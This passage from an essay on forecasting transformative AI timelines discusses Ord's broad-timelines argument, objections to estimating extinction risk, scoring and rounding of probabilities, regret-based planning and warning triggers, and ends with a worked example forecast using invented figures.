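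An AI forecaster can state her confidence by giving a number and describing the evidence in the same sentence, as in "12%, based mainly on one model and a rough guess about its errors." The IPCC's rules might not allow her to give a number, because a finding with limited evidence and low agreement gets only those two labels. The rules also forbid using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", and AI forecasters could sensibly adopt the same ban for "50%".

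Other advice in the guidance note also suits AI forecasting. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty and that groups become overconfident through discussion. They suggest that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also ask authors to report the tails of a distribution (the unlikely extremes), because an unlikely outcome can matter most if it does enough damage.

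### When a wide distribution is humble and when it hides evidence

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody should sum up an AI timeline as a single year. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

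One of Ord's reasons is that a single year misleads even when it is accurate. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo in which the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier.) Ord read this forecast as implying a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

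Readers tend to treat a median date as a deadline. Ord also worries that if that year passes without the predicted event, they may dismiss forecasters who had said there was a 50% chance it would come later.

His other reason is that well-informed experts disagree, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. This is a good argument for someone who can't judge which experts are more reliable, but it is weaker when the experts have track records. AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. They were probably off by decades, so their other dates now deserve less weight. Experts may also be forecasting different things. Averaging one person's date for automated coding with another's date for automated factories gives a broad distribution that doesn't describe either event.

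A wide interval gives little probability to any one year, a drawback forecasters notice only when someone scores them. An 80% interval from 3 to 100 years gives each year about 0.8% on average, while one ten years wide gives each year 8%. If the event happens inside the narrow interval, the narrow forecast gave the right year about ten times as much probability. If it happens outside, the narrow forecast loses points for overconfidence. The choice between these risks has to depend on the evidence, and the overconfident intervals in earlier cases are a reason to favor a wider interval.

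A forecaster also has to update a broad distribution when she gets new evidence. Suppose she gives equal chances to AI arriving by 2030, from 2031 to 2045, and later. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely if AI arrives by 2030 as in either other case. Her probabilities should become 60%, 20% and 20%, which is still a broad distribution. If she leaves the first at 33% because "nobody knows", she is using humility as an excuse to ignore the evidence.

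Readers can test a wide interval by asking the forecaster what makes it wide. She might attribute half the width to the chance of a government pause and a quarter to doubts about her data, which tells readers what to watch. If she can't name any source, she may have chosen a wide interval just because it looked safe.

### The case for giving no number

Some critics think forecasters should give no probability for the most extreme outcomes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

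A forecaster might justify a probability with past frequencies, a theory, or personal judgment. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can combine physics with a record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or lower.

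A good track record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good, except that they never give a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart with the Brier score, assuming they answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts, but no tournament could include that many questions about rare catastrophes either.

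Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that "some experts guessed 10%" doesn't meet that standard. Stating a probability doesn't guarantee understanding. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

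The usual reply is that a government can't avoid acting on a probability, even a rough and disputed one, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. A minister who rejects the rule on cost grounds is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below 2%, even without naming a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument about the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials behind them when they warned against the launch.

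A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a defensible political view but doesn't make the risk any lower.

Replacing numbers with words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into categories like the ones intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events.

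Those forecasters had many past questions to learn from, and their own questions resolved soon enough for the organizers to score the forecasts. Long-range AI forecasters have neither advantage, so only part of the result applies to them. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, rounding a probability from p to q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Rounding 12% to 10% worsens it by only 0.0004. Replacing 1% with "unlikely", which a reader might take to mean 17%, worsens it by about 0.026.

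Now suppose a long-range forecaster's probabilities are typically 15 points away from the best available estimate. That error alone costs 0.0225 on average, and rounding to the nearest ten points adds only about 0.0008. She can therefore write "about 10%" instead of "11.8%" with a clear conscience. Writing "possible" is a different matter, since readers could take it to mean 2% or 60%. (Very small risks are an exception to rounding, because 1% and 0.01% can call for completely different policies.)

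Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI forecasts is much weaker for timelines than for extinction. They accept forecasts of milestones such as test scores and economic effects, which occur often enough to show who predicts them well. But they object that these forecasts often define the milestones too weakly. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in math, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

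### Conditions, scenarios and triggers

A government can't learn from a single probability whether its actions would change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how different levels of investment or a diplomatic agreement would change a timeline. They also suggest using forecasts as military planners use scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

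In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. In the invented example below, each figure is the total cost of a plan in billions of dollars, including any damage from being unprepared. Regret is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan for the same future.

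| Plan | AI arrives by 2030 | 2031 to 2045 | Later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Start small and expand on warning | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Starting small has the smallest worst-case regret, which can be calculated without probabilities. Comparing expected costs does require probabilities, but they can be less precise than forecasters tend to assume. If the two later periods are equally likely, starting small has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of arrival by 2030 is below 50%. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 40% can therefore choose the same plan.

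The weakness of this method is that it relies on planners to list the futures and estimate the costs. If they overlook a future, the table will omit it, which is another case of structural error.

Starting small also works only if the warning comes early enough to respond. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Suppose an agency wants to be ready when AI has a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and horizons double every 3.5 months. A trigger at two working weeks, or 80 hours, gives about 16 months of warning. If the agency needs two years to hire and train people, it should set the trigger at about 17 hours instead.

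Some triggers also depend on information that outsiders don't have. Only AI companies know how much of their research AI has automated, and they can keep the evidence out of public reports, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A government that relies on such a trigger needs a legal or voluntary arrangement for getting this information.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive can't justify planning only for a late arrival, because an early one is also possible. Many officials nonetheless hear that the date is uncertain and conclude that they can wait. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't. Waiting for more certainty doesn't work either if the uncertainty lasts until AI arrives.

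Planners differ in which outcome they find convenient. A minister with a tight budget may prefer transformative AI to arrive late, while a researcher whose project would produce results within two years may prefer it to arrive early. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be relying too heavily on early dates. He points out that a new book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees only about a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book has about an 80% chance of being in time.

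### A forecast written out

A good forecast can include most of these practices in less than a page. The one below continues the office-work example from the start of this section, with invented numbers:

> The event is the sale of an AI system that completes at least 90% of 1,000 tasks, which an independent tester draws at random each year from the computer work of American employees. The system must cost less than the employees and make no more errors than they do. The chance that this happens is 12% by the end of 2030, 31% by the end of 2035, 60% by the end of 2045 and 77% by the end of 2060. The median is 2042, and the 80% interval runs from 2030 to some time after 2060. These figures include a 10% chance that governments will soon stop companies from training larger models for at least five years. The chance by the end of 2035 is 15% if they do and 33% if they don't. The forecasters'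 model gives 4%, 25%, 60% and 80% for the same four dates, and they think there is a 70% chance that its structure is right. If it is wrong, they would give 30%, 45%, 60% and 70%, based on forecasts by three groups that use other methods. The evidence is limited, and those groups disagree. The forecasters will revise the 12% after the tester's results for 2028. They will raise it to 35% if the best system completes more than half of the tasks, and lower it to 10% if it completes between a fifth and a half, or to 2% if it completes less than a fifth.

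The adjustment raises the early probabilities and lowers the last one, so it widens the distribution at both ends. With the model alone, the 80% interval would have started in 2032.

Readers can also check whether the planned revisions are consistent with the current forecast. Suppose the forecasters think the three possible results for 2028 have chances of 20%, 40% and 40%. The weighted average of the revised probabilities is then 0.2 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 11.8%, which matches the current forecast. If the average were 20%, the forecasters would expect to raise their forecast later, so they should raise it now.
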